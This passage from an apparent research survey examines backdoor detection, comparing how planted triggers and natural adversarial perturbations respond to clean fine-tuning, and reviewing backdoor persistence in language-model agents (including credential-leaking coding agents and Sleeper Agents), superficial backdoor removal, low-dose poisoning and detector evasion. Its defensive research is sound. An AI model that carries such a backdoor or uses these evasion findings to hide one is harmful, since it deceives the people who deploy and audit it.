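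|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 0.001 | 100% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.01 | 5% | 97.7% | 82.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.01 | 10% | 97.7% | 77.2% |
| Sha and colleagues | varying, up to 0.1 | 10% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| Sha and colleagues | varying, up to 0.1 | 100% | 99.7% | 8.2% |

A high learning rate worked only with enough data. With 20% of the data, the varying rate reduced the ASR to 4.4%.

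In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) had more success with ordinary fine-tuning. When they poisoned 10% or more of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 2% of the clean data removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA. This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' result for Blended. Min and colleagues used less data, so the amount of data can't explain the conflict. However, they tried learning rates up to 0.03 and used a slightly different network. Neither group tested which difference was responsible.

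At lower poisoning rates Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually failed:

| Attack | 1% poisoned, before and after | 0.5% poisoned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100%, 99.8% | 100%, 99.1% |
| Blended | 98.1%, 82.4% | 92.5%, 76.0% |
| SSBA | 79.5%, 30.2% | 50.2%, 12.7% |
| Label-consistent (a clean-label attack) | 99.2%, 94.8% | 100%, 99.96% |

The ASR fell by less than 20 points in six of the eight cases. Even BadNets, which fine-tuning removed easily in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, was almost unaffected.

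Min and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's internal features. In a model with 10% poisoning, images stamped with the Blended trigger formed their own cluster, apart from real images of the target class. Fine-tuning can then stop the model from assigning that cluster to the target class without changing how it classifies the real images. With 1% poisoning, the stamped images were mixed in with the real ones, so clean fine-tuning that preserves the model's response to the real images also tends to preserve its response to the trigger.

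They tested this explanation by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones and retraining the layers below it, which forces the features to change. The ASR fell to an average of 15.1% across the eight cases, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Lie Detector*'s main experiments poisoned 10% of the data, a favourable test of the premise. Real attackers may poison much less. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

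### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), five clean-up methods, most of them stronger than ordinary fine-tuning, reduced the ASR to low levels. The backdoors returned after a few epochs of training on a small dataset that included some images stamped with the trigger. For two of the best methods, the ASR rose again by an average of 82 and 85 percentage points. Models that had never been backdoored kept a low ASR after the same training, so the cleaned models must have retained something of the backdoor.

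Sha and colleagues saw a milder version of this. After they removed a BadNets backdoor, an attacker could put it back in two epochs, compared with seven to plant it in a clean model.

Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of its backdoored original. With most clean-up methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the original made up more than half of the mixture. They then fine-tuned models on correctly labeled images that carried the real trigger, which only a defender who knows the trigger can do. For those models, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the original made up over 80% of the mixture. Most methods seem to stop soon after the backdoor becomes inactive, leaving the model close to its backdoored original.

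The detection test only needs the ASR to fall, even if the fall is superficial. But an institution that gets a positive result shouldn't assume that its fine-tuned copy of the model is safe to use.

### Language models

In language models, clean fine-tuning often greatly weakens simple backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary BadNets triggers stopped working entirely in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and kept less than 5% of their effect in one with 1 billion. A variant of the attack kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

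Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, language models that solve programming tasks by running commands. In their backdoored agents, a comment in the code triggered a command that leaked credentials. They fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean examples of completed tasks, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving new tasks:

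| Model size | ASR at the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The fine-tuning test would easily detect all three backdoors. These models also had more to learn from the clean data than Zhu and colleagues' image classifiers did. In the largest of these models, the average fine-tuning loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03.

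Reinforcement learning barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), and a one-point change is not meaningful with 100 test inputs. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the first possible position in a task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A buyer who used this kind of training instead of supervised fine-tuning would see no drop in ASR and conclude that the model had no backdoor.

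The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to Zhan and colleagues, its models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the backdoor survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In one configuration the models inserted slightly more security flaws after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be due to either noise or improved ability. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the backdoors also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

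*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can persist through later training, but not that this is typical. One likely reason Zhan and colleagues got different results is that their clean examples came from the same kind of coding task in which the backdoor operated. Their training therefore taught the agent to issue normal commands in situations very similar to those where it would otherwise have issued the malicious one.

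Huang and colleagues studied what happens to an unknown backdoor when a defender plants a second, known one on top of it. Across 115 runs with an 8-billion-parameter agent, the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. The original survived fully in 15% of runs and partly in 10%, and in the other 19% the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then eliminated nearly all the surviving backdoors, though traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers. The defender's data contain a trigger, so this isn't clean fine-tuning, but it shows another way a fall in ASR can mislead, because a trigger that no longer produces the original output may still control the model.

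### Missed backdoors

Attackers who design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning can make the fine-tuning test more likely to miss it, as both Zhan and colleagues and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* show.

A backdoor can also pass the test without any such effort. Suppose a company downloads Zhan and colleagues' backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on clean data without knowing about the backdoor, and sells the result. The trigger's ASR is now 20%, so even a fall to zero would not exceed the threshold. The buyer would clear the model, even though the trigger would still make it leak credentials one time in five.

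*Lie Detector*'s perfect detection of Blended and ISSBA on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the small drops in attack success rate (ASR) that Zhu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues measured. *Lie Detector* may have used a higher learning rate, or the candidate triggers its search recovered may have been more fragile than the planted ones. We can't tell without its learning rate or ASRs.

A buyer could try to make clean fine-tuning weaken a planted trigger by fine-tuning more aggressively. When Sha and colleagues had only 10% of the clean data, raising the maximum learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the Blended attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same increase lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 88.1%. Fine-tuning this aggressively could also break natural triggers and so cause false positives.

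## Whether an adversarial perturbation survives fine-tuning

Even gentle fine-tuning on clean data might break some natural triggers, which would violate the test's second, unstated premise that they survive. A trigger search fits its pattern to one set of weights and keeps the pattern as small as possible, so a candidate from a clean model may only just work. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and if the candidate's ASR falls by more than 20 points as a result, the *Lie Detector* rule wrongly flags the model.

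### Margin

Let z_t(x') be the score that a model gives class t for a stamped image x'. The pattern's margin on this image is

m = z_t(x') − the highest score of any other class

The pattern works on an image if the margin m is above 0, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which it works. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a pattern with large margins without lowering its ASR.

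An attack that looks for the smallest change to a single image moves that image barely past the decision boundary. DeepFool, for example, stops as soon as the image crosses it. A universal perturbation applies the same change to every image, and some images start further from the boundary than others. A change large enough to move the most distant images across the boundary pushes the rest well past it.

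As an invented example, suppose the margins of unstamped images for class t are normally distributed with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. A universal pattern raises all of these margins by the same amount. Fine-tuning then reduces this increase by a fifth for every pattern and changes nothing else.

| Pattern | Average push | Average margin | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each image, stopping 0.1 past the border | 6.1 | 0.1 | 100% | under 1% |
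| Strong universal pattern | 10.65 | 4.65 | 99% | 90% |
| Weaker universal pattern | 7.68 | 1.68 | 80% | 53% |

With a threshold of 20 points, the rule would clear the strong universal pattern but wrongly flag the other two, since nobody planted any of the three. The weaker one is a realistic worry, because four of the eleven types of natural pattern that Tao and colleagues tried on clean CIFAR-10 models had average success rates between 58% and 80%.

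The penalty on size makes the problem worse. Neural Cleanse shrinks its candidate while more than 99% of the stamped images stay in the target class, which removes any margin the pattern doesn't need. It does the same on a backdoored model, so the candidate it recovers there may have much less margin than the planted trigger, which the attacker trained the model to recognise with high confidence. This could explain how *Lie Detector* caught backdoors whose planted triggers barely weaken in other experiments. But if a small margin makes candidates from backdoored models weaken under fine-tuning, it may do the same to candidates from clean models.

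Natural triggers made of class features are somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning than noise-like perturbations, because clean data reinforce the model's response to class features but not to noise-like patterns. In the toy model, for example, fine-tuning would have strengthened the response to a pattern that imitates the useful feature.

Theory also gives a reason to expect some perturbations to survive. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that images come from a smooth generator fed with random numbers, and derives a lower bound on the share of images that a small perturbation can push into another class. If the same perturbation has to fool two classifiers, the bound drops by only 2δ, where δ is the share of images on which they disagree. So if fine-tuning changes a model's answers on 2% of images, the bound drops by 4 percentage points. But the theorem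 only shows that shared perturbations exist, and a search on the original model may return one that doesn't work on the fine-tuned model.

### Random noise in the weights

Jin and colleagues tested how well adversarial and backdoor inputs withstand changes to a model's weights. They used four backdoored models: one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. Three of the triggers were small patterns in one place, and the fourth was a watermark spread over the whole face image.

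They made 100 copies of each model, adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the fully connected layers, which come last in these networks. They ran 500 clean images, 500 adversarial examples and 500 images stamped with the planted trigger through the copies, and counted how many copies changed each image's label. They made the adversarial examples with the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works on one particular image.

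They repeated this at two noise levels. With weak noise, many of the copies changed the labels of most adversarial examples, while clean and stamped images mostly kept theirs. With strong noise, most clean images changed labels too, but the stamped images were still classified as the attacker's class. Adversarial examples were thus the most sensitive to the noise, followed by clean images and then backdoor inputs.

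Jin and colleagues explain this by how far images lie from the decision boundary. The C&W attack moves an image just across the boundary, whereas a fixed trigger has to work on every image and so moves most of them far past it. However, strong noise did change the labels of some stamped images. When the noise was replaced with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, stamped digits were no more robust than clean ones. They think this is because only a few neurons carry the backdoor in such a small network.

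In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in text classifiers built on the language model BERT. When they changed the weights at random, the predictions for inputs with a trigger moved less than those for clean inputs. A detector based on this difference caught about 89% to 93% of backdoor inputs on three datasets when the triggers were characters, words or sentences, and about 70% to 76% when the trigger was a writing style. They didn't compare backdoor inputs with adversarial ones.

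Jin and colleagues found the opposite order to the one the fine-tuning test relies on. If clean fine-tuning acted like their noise, adversarial perturbations would lose their effect while planted triggers kept theirs, so the test would flag clean models and miss backdoored ones.

### Why fine-tuning may act differently

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, and this can matter more than how far it moves them. If the weights change by Δθ, the margin changes by approximately

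‖∇m‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos φ

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights and φ is the angle between this gradient and Δθ. For a random change to n weights, cos φ is typically about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights. Noise must therefore move the weights a long way to have much effect. A change that points straight along the gradient is a thousand times more effective for its length.

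With a planted trigger, φ may be close to 90 degrees, so fine-tuning can leave the trigger intact even if it moves the weights further than the noise did. A natural trigger exploits weights that the clean data also affect, so φ can be far from 90 degrees, and fine-tuning can raise or lower the margin depending on whether the clean data support the trigger.

The noise experiment also compared unusually fragile perturbations with unusually robust triggers. Jin and colleagues fitted each adversarial perturbation to one image, whereas a candidate trigger has to work on nearly all images. They also used the real planted triggers, which may be more robust than the candidates a search recovers.

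So the result doesn't refute the second premise, but it does show that when a pattern stops working after the weights change, that alone isn't a sign that somebody planted it.

### Perturbations on fine-tuned models

Several researchers have measured whether adversarial perturbations still work after a model is fine-tuned, usually to study attacks. Many developers start from a public pretrained model, so an attacker can prepare a perturbation on that model and use it against the fine-tuned one. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies this threat for vision transformers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transfer better from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned version than between independently trained models.

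Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether universal perturbations survive fine-tuning. They computed each perturbation on a model pretrained on ImageNet, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned the model on ten other datasets, including photographs of cars, pets and food, and added the same perturbation to the new test images. The table shows the share of perturbed images that a ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, misclassified.

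| Perturbation | ImageNet, before fine-tuning | Average of ten new tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 88.1% | 43.9% |
| The same with momentum added to the search | 94.6% | 59.4% |
| Attack on the first layer | 37.4% | 67.0% |

The ordinary universal perturbation lost 44 points, more than twice the threshold in *Lie Detector*. This counts against the second premise, although the conditions were much harsher than in the fine-tuning test. The models had to learn new classes, which should change the weights more than further training on the same task. Also, a candidate trigger must produce one particular class, whereas these error rates count any wrong answer, including the roughly 13% of images that the fine-tuned models misclassified without a perturbation.

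The attack on the first layer did better after fine-tuning than before. It maximizes that layer's activations without using the model's predictions. Ban and Dong found that the lower layers change least during fine-tuning, probably because they detect edges and textures that matter in every kind of photograph. A trigger search works with the class scores at the top of the network, much like the ordinary universal perturbation, so its candidates may be among the less durable perturbations unless they happen to exploit low-level features.

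Ban and Dong also argue that a perturbation is more likely to work on new data if the search adjusts it in a consistent direction. They compared successive adjustments, each based on a different image. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for the first-layer attack but only 0.0018 for the ordinary universal perturbation, whose adjustments were therefore almost unrelated. Consistency can't fully explain performance after fine-tuning, though, because the version with momentum had an even lower similarity of 0.0008 and still outperformed the ordinary one.

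The length of fine-tuning also matters, and a perturbation can unexpectedly become more effective as fine-tuning continues. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, one model classified 55% of perturbed images correctly after five epochs but only 29% after nineteen, while its accuracy on clean images rose by 1.6 points. If this also happens when the task stays the same, an institution that stops early could measure a large fall in ASR that would have been small after longer training.

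Perturbations fitted to single images can also survive fine-tuning. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to perturb each image separately so that an image encoder would represent it almost exactly like one chosen "threat image". They then trained an STL10 classifier on the encoder's features, either keeping the encoder's weights fixed or fine-tuning them along with the classifier.

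Lei and colleagues report results for fine-tuned versions of six encoders, with the generator trained on each of three datasets. In 16 of these 18 cases, the share of images that ended up in the threat image's class was less than 3 points lower than with fixed weights. Both exceptions involved the same encoder. Its rate fell by 15 points in one case and by 28 points, from 98.9% to 70.7%, in the other. Only the 28-point drop would exceed the threshold. The attack may survive fine-tuning somewhat less well overall than in these results, because they leave out four encoders on which it had been less reliable even with fixed weights.

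This seems to contradict the noise experiment, in which perturbations fitted to single images were the most fragile inputs. Lei and colleagues attribute the survival to the encoder's weights, which were already close to their final values and barely changed. A large margin could also explain it. If the encoder represents a perturbed image almost exactly like the threat image, the perturbed image should have about as large a margin as a real image of the class, whereas a C&W perturbation stops near the border. Perturbations may be fragile more because the attack stopped as soon as it worked than because they fit one image.

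Adversarial prompts for language models also carry over to fine-tuned versions. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts that made pretrained models comply with harmful requests, then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model. The prompts worked significantly better on versions of the model they were optimised on than on versions of unrelated models. A linear classifier could predict from the pretrained model's internal states which prompts would carry over, so the difference between fragile and durable prompts exists before fine-tuning. But the comparison with unrelated models doesn't show whether fine-tuning lowers the prompts' success rate by more or less than 20 points.

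A defender might be able to make natural candidates less fragile. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) points out that existing methods compute universal perturbations for fixed weights. Its method varies both the weights and the data during the search, and the resulting perturbations worked better on new ImageNet images and on other models. A trigger search that did the same would presumably return candidates that keep more of their ASR after fine-tuning, which should reduce false positives. But candidates from backdoored models would probably become more durable too, so the test might miss more backdoors.

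### Training against the trigger

A small experiment in *EX-RAY*, on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, supports the second premise, though with a different kind of training. A scanner recovered a trigger from each model, natural in the clean ones and planted in the backdoored ones. *EX-RAY* then stamped this trigger on training images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model on them to make it unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class. It repeated this until the model had lost a set amount of accuracy, and measured how large a trigger a new search needed.

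| | Natural triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before | 25.8 | 19 |
| Average trigger size after | 60.2 | 97 |
| Average accuracy before | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Average accuracy after | 85.9% | 85.4% |

The required size grew about fivefold for planted triggers and slightly more than doubled for natural ones. Unlearning natural triggers also reduced accuracy more, by 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for planted ones. *EX-RAY* attributes this to the features that make up the triggers. A planted trigger is foreign to the ordinary data, so a model can unlearn it with little loss of accuracy. A natural trigger may consist of features that the model needs to distinguish two similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

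Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that such weaknesses persist after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean ImageNet network for five epochs on images that carried universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network. The new perturbation fooled the network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. A second round didn't reduce the rate further; it was 80.0%.

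Neither experiment tests clean fine-tuning, because both used training images that contained the pattern, so every step acted directly on the model's response to it. Both also searched for a new pattern after training, while the fine-tuning test measures how well the old pattern still works. A model may resist the old pattern and still be vulnerable to a new one of the same size.

Even so, the contrast in *EX-RAY* supports the fine-tuning test, and the paper's explanation for it should also apply to clean data. The evidence is thin, since it consists of averages from ten models with no measure of spread, and the paper presents it only as an initial insight. *EX-RAY* also notes that some natural triggers come from dataset biases, which better data can correct. If the institution's clean data lack the bias, ordinary fine-tuning could remove such a trigger, as in the watermark case.

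### The missing experiment

No published study seems to report how much ASR falls for both planted and natural triggers under the same clean fine-tuning. Researchers studying backdoor removal fine-tune backdoored models, while those studying attack transfer fine-tune clean ones, and the two groups use different data, settings and measures of success. Tao and colleagues tested natural triggers against fine-tuning combined with pruning, and *Lie Detector* reports only verdicts.

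A direct comparison would be straightforward:

1. Train 100 clean and 100 backdoored classifiers on the same task, using several attacks and poisoning rates.
2. Run the same trigger search on all of them, and measure each candidate's ASR and margins on images that the search didn't use. For the backdoored models, measure the planted triggers too.
3. Fine-tune every model on the same clean data for the same task, and repeat the measurements after each epoch. Do this at several learning rates.
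4. As a control, take the original models and move their weights equally far in random directions.

The experimenters would also have to check that their planted triggers work because of the backdoor. Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that a genuine trigger should hardly affect a clean model. They call a trigger "weak" if it raises the share of images that a clean model puts in the target class by at most a small amount, such as 10 percentage points. Many triggers in earlier attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, behave more like universal adversarial perturbations. If such a trigger has an ASR of 98% in the backdoored model and 85% in a clean one, completely erasing the backdoor would lower the ASR by only 13 points, so the rule would clear the model.

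The most informative test would compare planted and natural candidates that start with similar attack success rates (ASR) and margins. If the planted ones still lose more ASR, fine-tuning is sensitive to something that distinguishes backdoors from natural weaknesses. If both lose about the same, the test measures only how close a pattern was to failing, and the control would show whether random noise measures that equally well.

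## Other tests for separating planted triggers from natural ones

Some tests compare the features a candidate trigger uses with those of the class it produces, and others change the model's weights in some way other than clean fine-tuning.

### Comparing a trigger with the classes it confuses

*EX-RAY* tests whether a candidate trigger uses the features that already distinguish the two classes. It gives the example of a clean, publicly available ImageNet model, where a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos.

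The method takes its candidate triggers from another scanner. This is usually ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to guess the target class and then searches for a patch that produces it. Suppose a candidate makes the model put images of a victim class V in a target class T. The method then checks it in three steps, a procedure called symmetric feature differencing:

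1. Record the model's activations for clean images of V and T in a late layer. Find the smallest set of features that, when swapped between a V image and a T image, also swaps the two predictions.
2. Do the same for V images with and without the candidate trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, the trigger is natural.

If all of a model's candidates are natural, the method classifies the model as clean.

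To write the swap as a formula, let g be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h the rest. A mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 means a complete swap and 0.5 an even mixture. The search makes the sum of M as small as possible while satisfying

h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T

Under the first condition, copying the masked features from the V image into the T image changes the prediction to V. The second condition is the same with V and T swapped. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the same work, explains why the mask has to be small. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping both noses and mouths would also swap the predictions, but swapping the mouths is unnecessary.

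Both conditions matter because a natural trigger can work by hiding the features of V instead of adding those of T. A method that used only the second condition could miss such a trigger's connection to the two classes.

Call the mask from the first step M₁ and the mask from the second M₂. The trigger counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > 0.8 × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where the minimum on the left is taken feature by feature. Here is an invented example with five features:

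| Mask | Values | Sum | Overlap with M₁ | Overlap needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, between the classes | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | | | |
| M₂ of candidate A | 0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.52 | natural |
| M₂ of candidate B | 1, 0, 1, 0.2, 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.76 | planted |

The search for masks is partly random and uses few images, so the masks of a natural trigger may overlap less than they should. As a second check, the method swaps the two masks. If the swapped masks still change the predictions as intended more than 80% of the time, it classifies the trigger as natural despite the small overlap.

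### Results on the TrojAI models

The TrojAI competition provided hundreds of clean models to test this on. In round 2, the models sorted synthetic traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes, some of them very similar. In the backdoored models, the trigger was either a coloured polygon on the sign or a photo filter. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a trigger resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored.

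The table shows how many models ABS flagged before and after the feature comparison removed the natural triggers.

| Models | Clean, ABS alone | Clean, with comparison | Backdoored, ABS alone | Backdoored, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 218 of 552 | 19 of 552 | 254 of 276 | 198 of 276 |
| Round 2, filters | 293 of 552 | 32 of 552 | 260 of 276 | 204 of 276 |
| Round 3, polygons | 208 of 504 | 46 of 504 | 235 of 252 | 200 of 252 |
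| Round 3, filters | 334 of 504 | 39 of 504 | 213 of 252 | 149 of 252 |
| Round 4, polygons | 355 of 504 | 53 of 504 | 137 of 143 | 105 of 143 |
| Round 4, filters | 376 of 504 | 46 of 504 | 331 of 361 | 242 of 361 |

For the round 2 polygons, the false-positive rate fell from 39.5% to 3.4%, but the share of missed backdoors rose from 8% to 28%. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88%. The gain was this large partly because there were twice as many clean models as backdoored ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would have risen from 76% to 84%.

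The full method still balances detections against false positives better than simpler comparisons do. One alternative compared only the neurons that contributed most to a prediction, as estimated by DeepLIFT. It left 11 false positives but caught only 152 of the 276 backdoored models. Without the first of the two swap conditions, the method left 19 false positives, the same as the full version, but caught only 157 backdoored models.

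The results don't seem to come from tuning the method to these particular models. ABS with the feature comparison ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3 on separate test models, and only the organisers knew which of those had backdoors.

The comparison also helped Neural Cleanse, though the result was less useful. False positives fell from 332 to 73 of the 552 clean models, but detections also fell, from 180 to 127. *EX-RAY* lists 252 backdoored models for this experiment, but the accuracies it reports fit 276. If 276 is correct, Neural Cleanse missed about a third of the backdoored models on its own and more than half with the comparison added.

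### Larger triggers and more false positives

The scanner needs a limit on the size of the triggers it returns. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a low limit would miss some of them. But a high limit leads to more false positives, because large natural triggers are easy to find. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models, almost twice as many as with the 900-pixel limit used in the main experiment.

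The feature comparison reduces this problem without removing it:

| Size limit, round 2 polygons | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 900 pixels | 19 of 552 | 198 of 276 |
| 1,200 pixels | 30 of 552 | 203 of 276 |
| 1,600 pixels | 46 of 552 | 210 of 276 |

Raising the limit from 900 to 1,600 pixels caught 12 more backdoored models but wrongly flagged 27 more clean ones.

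The number of clean images also affects the false-positive rate. In round 4 the organisers supplied only 2 to 5, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. *EX-RAY* attributes the especially high false-positive rates in that round to this difference, because a pattern that has to work on so few images is easier to find by chance.

How the models are trained also affects the false-positive rate. For round 3, the organisers increased the distance between classes with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small input changes. ABS had a lower false-positive rate in that round than in round 2. This fits a hypothesis in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that detectors have higher false-positive rates when clean models have more natural vulnerabilities.

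### When the comparison fails

The method can produce both false positives and false negatives. It wrongly flagged a clean model with two classes so alike that even their central symbols looked similar. Almost any small disturbance could turn one class into the other, so ABS found a pattern that resembled neither, and the pattern's features didn't match those that separated the classes. Noise-like universal perturbations may cause false positives for the same reason, since they don't have to contain recognisable features of the target class.

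The other model had a backdoor. Its victim and target classes differed mainly in whether the sign had a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. The trigger used the same features as the border, so the method classified it as natural. Like Khaddaj and colleagues' hats, the trigger looked like an ordinary feature of the data, though here the resemblance was accidental.

The method can work well when the trigger is made of ordinary objects that don't belong to the target class. In one composite attack, a car and an aeroplane together triggered the label "bird", and the recovered pattern contained wheels, which birds lack. With a size limit large enough to find such triggers, ABS flagged all 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The feature comparison cleared 16 of them and still detected all five backdoored models. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 80% to 88% against several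 attacks with large or changing triggers, compared with 50% to 70% for three existing scanners.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the model to give stamped images the same internal activations as real images of the target class. In *EX-RAY*'s test of this attack, the method kept catching the backdoor, but its false-positive rate on 20 clean models rose from 0 to 65% as the attack got stronger. The attack can't change the clean models, so the experimenters presumably had to adjust the threshold to keep catching the backdoored model. At the strength that led to the 65% rate, the attack also reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might make a buyer suspicious.

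### Removing a class's own features from the search

The feature comparison examines a trigger after the search has found it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead changes the search so that natural features count for less. The method can be added to several existing detectors.

One of these detectors is MMBD. For each class, it searches for an input that gives this class the largest possible margin over every other class. It flags the model if one of these margins is unusually large, because models tend to respond very strongly to planted triggers. But a class with distinctive features may have a large margin without any backdoor. Such a margin causes a false positive in a clean model and can hide the target class in a backdoored one.

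A linear classifier shows how removing these features helps. Suppose it gives an input y the score w·y for each class, and training builds each class's weights w from the images of that class. If an attacker poisons the data, the target class's weights also contain a part that comes from the trigger. In this invented example, the three numbers are the weights on features of class A, features of class B and the trigger:

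| Class | Weights | Largest score | Largest score without the class's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| B, the attacker's target | (0, 3, 2) | 3.6 | 2 |

Each class's score is the highest that any input of length 1 can reach. With no other restriction, the clean class, A, looks more suspicious than the backdoored class, B. If the input must also be orthogonal to all the training images of the class, A's score falls to zero, while B keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

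In a neural network the separation is only approximate. For each class t, the method uses ten clean images to learn a mask v_t over the activations a(x) in the last convolutional layer. The mask selects features that are enough to classify the images and without which the classification fails. MMBD's search for an input z then becomes

minimise −margin_t(z) + λ·C_t(z)

where C_t(z) is the average, over the clean images x of class t, of

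max(0, cos(a(z), v_t·a(x)))

The cosine is close to 1 if the input has the same features as real images of the class, so the penalty steers the search away from those features. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested ten clean models on each of three datasets, running every detector five times per model from different random starting points. These are the shares of runs that wrongly flagged a clean model, before and after they added the penalty:

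| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MMBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28%, 30% | 38%, 28% | 14%, 4% |
| German traffic signs | 38%, 26% | 58%, 34% | 24%, 14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | 90%, 72% | 0%, 0% | 22%, 12% |

PT-RED looks for the smallest change that, when added to images of one class, makes the model classify most of them as another. The penalty lowered the false-positive rate in seven of the nine cases. However, 50 runs on ten models are much less informative than runs on 50 models would be, and one clean model that a detector always flags adds 10 percentage points to the false-positive rate. MMBD's improvement from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 means five fewer false positives in 50 runs.

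The false positive rate also depends on how many clean images are available. With one image per class instead of ten, the improved MMBD flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 30% of runs, but with 100 images per class it flagged none.

To make detection difficult, Yang and colleagues poisoned only as much data as each attack needed for an ASR of about 90%. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. Under these conditions the penalty helped considerably, although the improved MMBD still missed many backdoors:

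| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Data poisoned | MMBD | MMBD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, any class to the target | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Label-consistent, any class to the target | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| Bpp (reduced colour depth), any class to the target | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| BadNets, one class to the target | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| WaNet, one class to the target | 5% | 0% | 20% |

Raising the poisoning rate to 10% made the Bpp backdoor much easier to find, and the improved MMBD then detected it in 88% of runs.

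The attacker can also make a backdoor more selective. To make the trigger turn only cats into dogs, for example, the attacker stamps it on some images of other animals and keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore it on those animals. When Yang and colleagues added this step to the one-class BadNets attack, the improved MMBD's detection rate fell from 96% to 70%, and then to 46% when they added more of these correctly labelled images.

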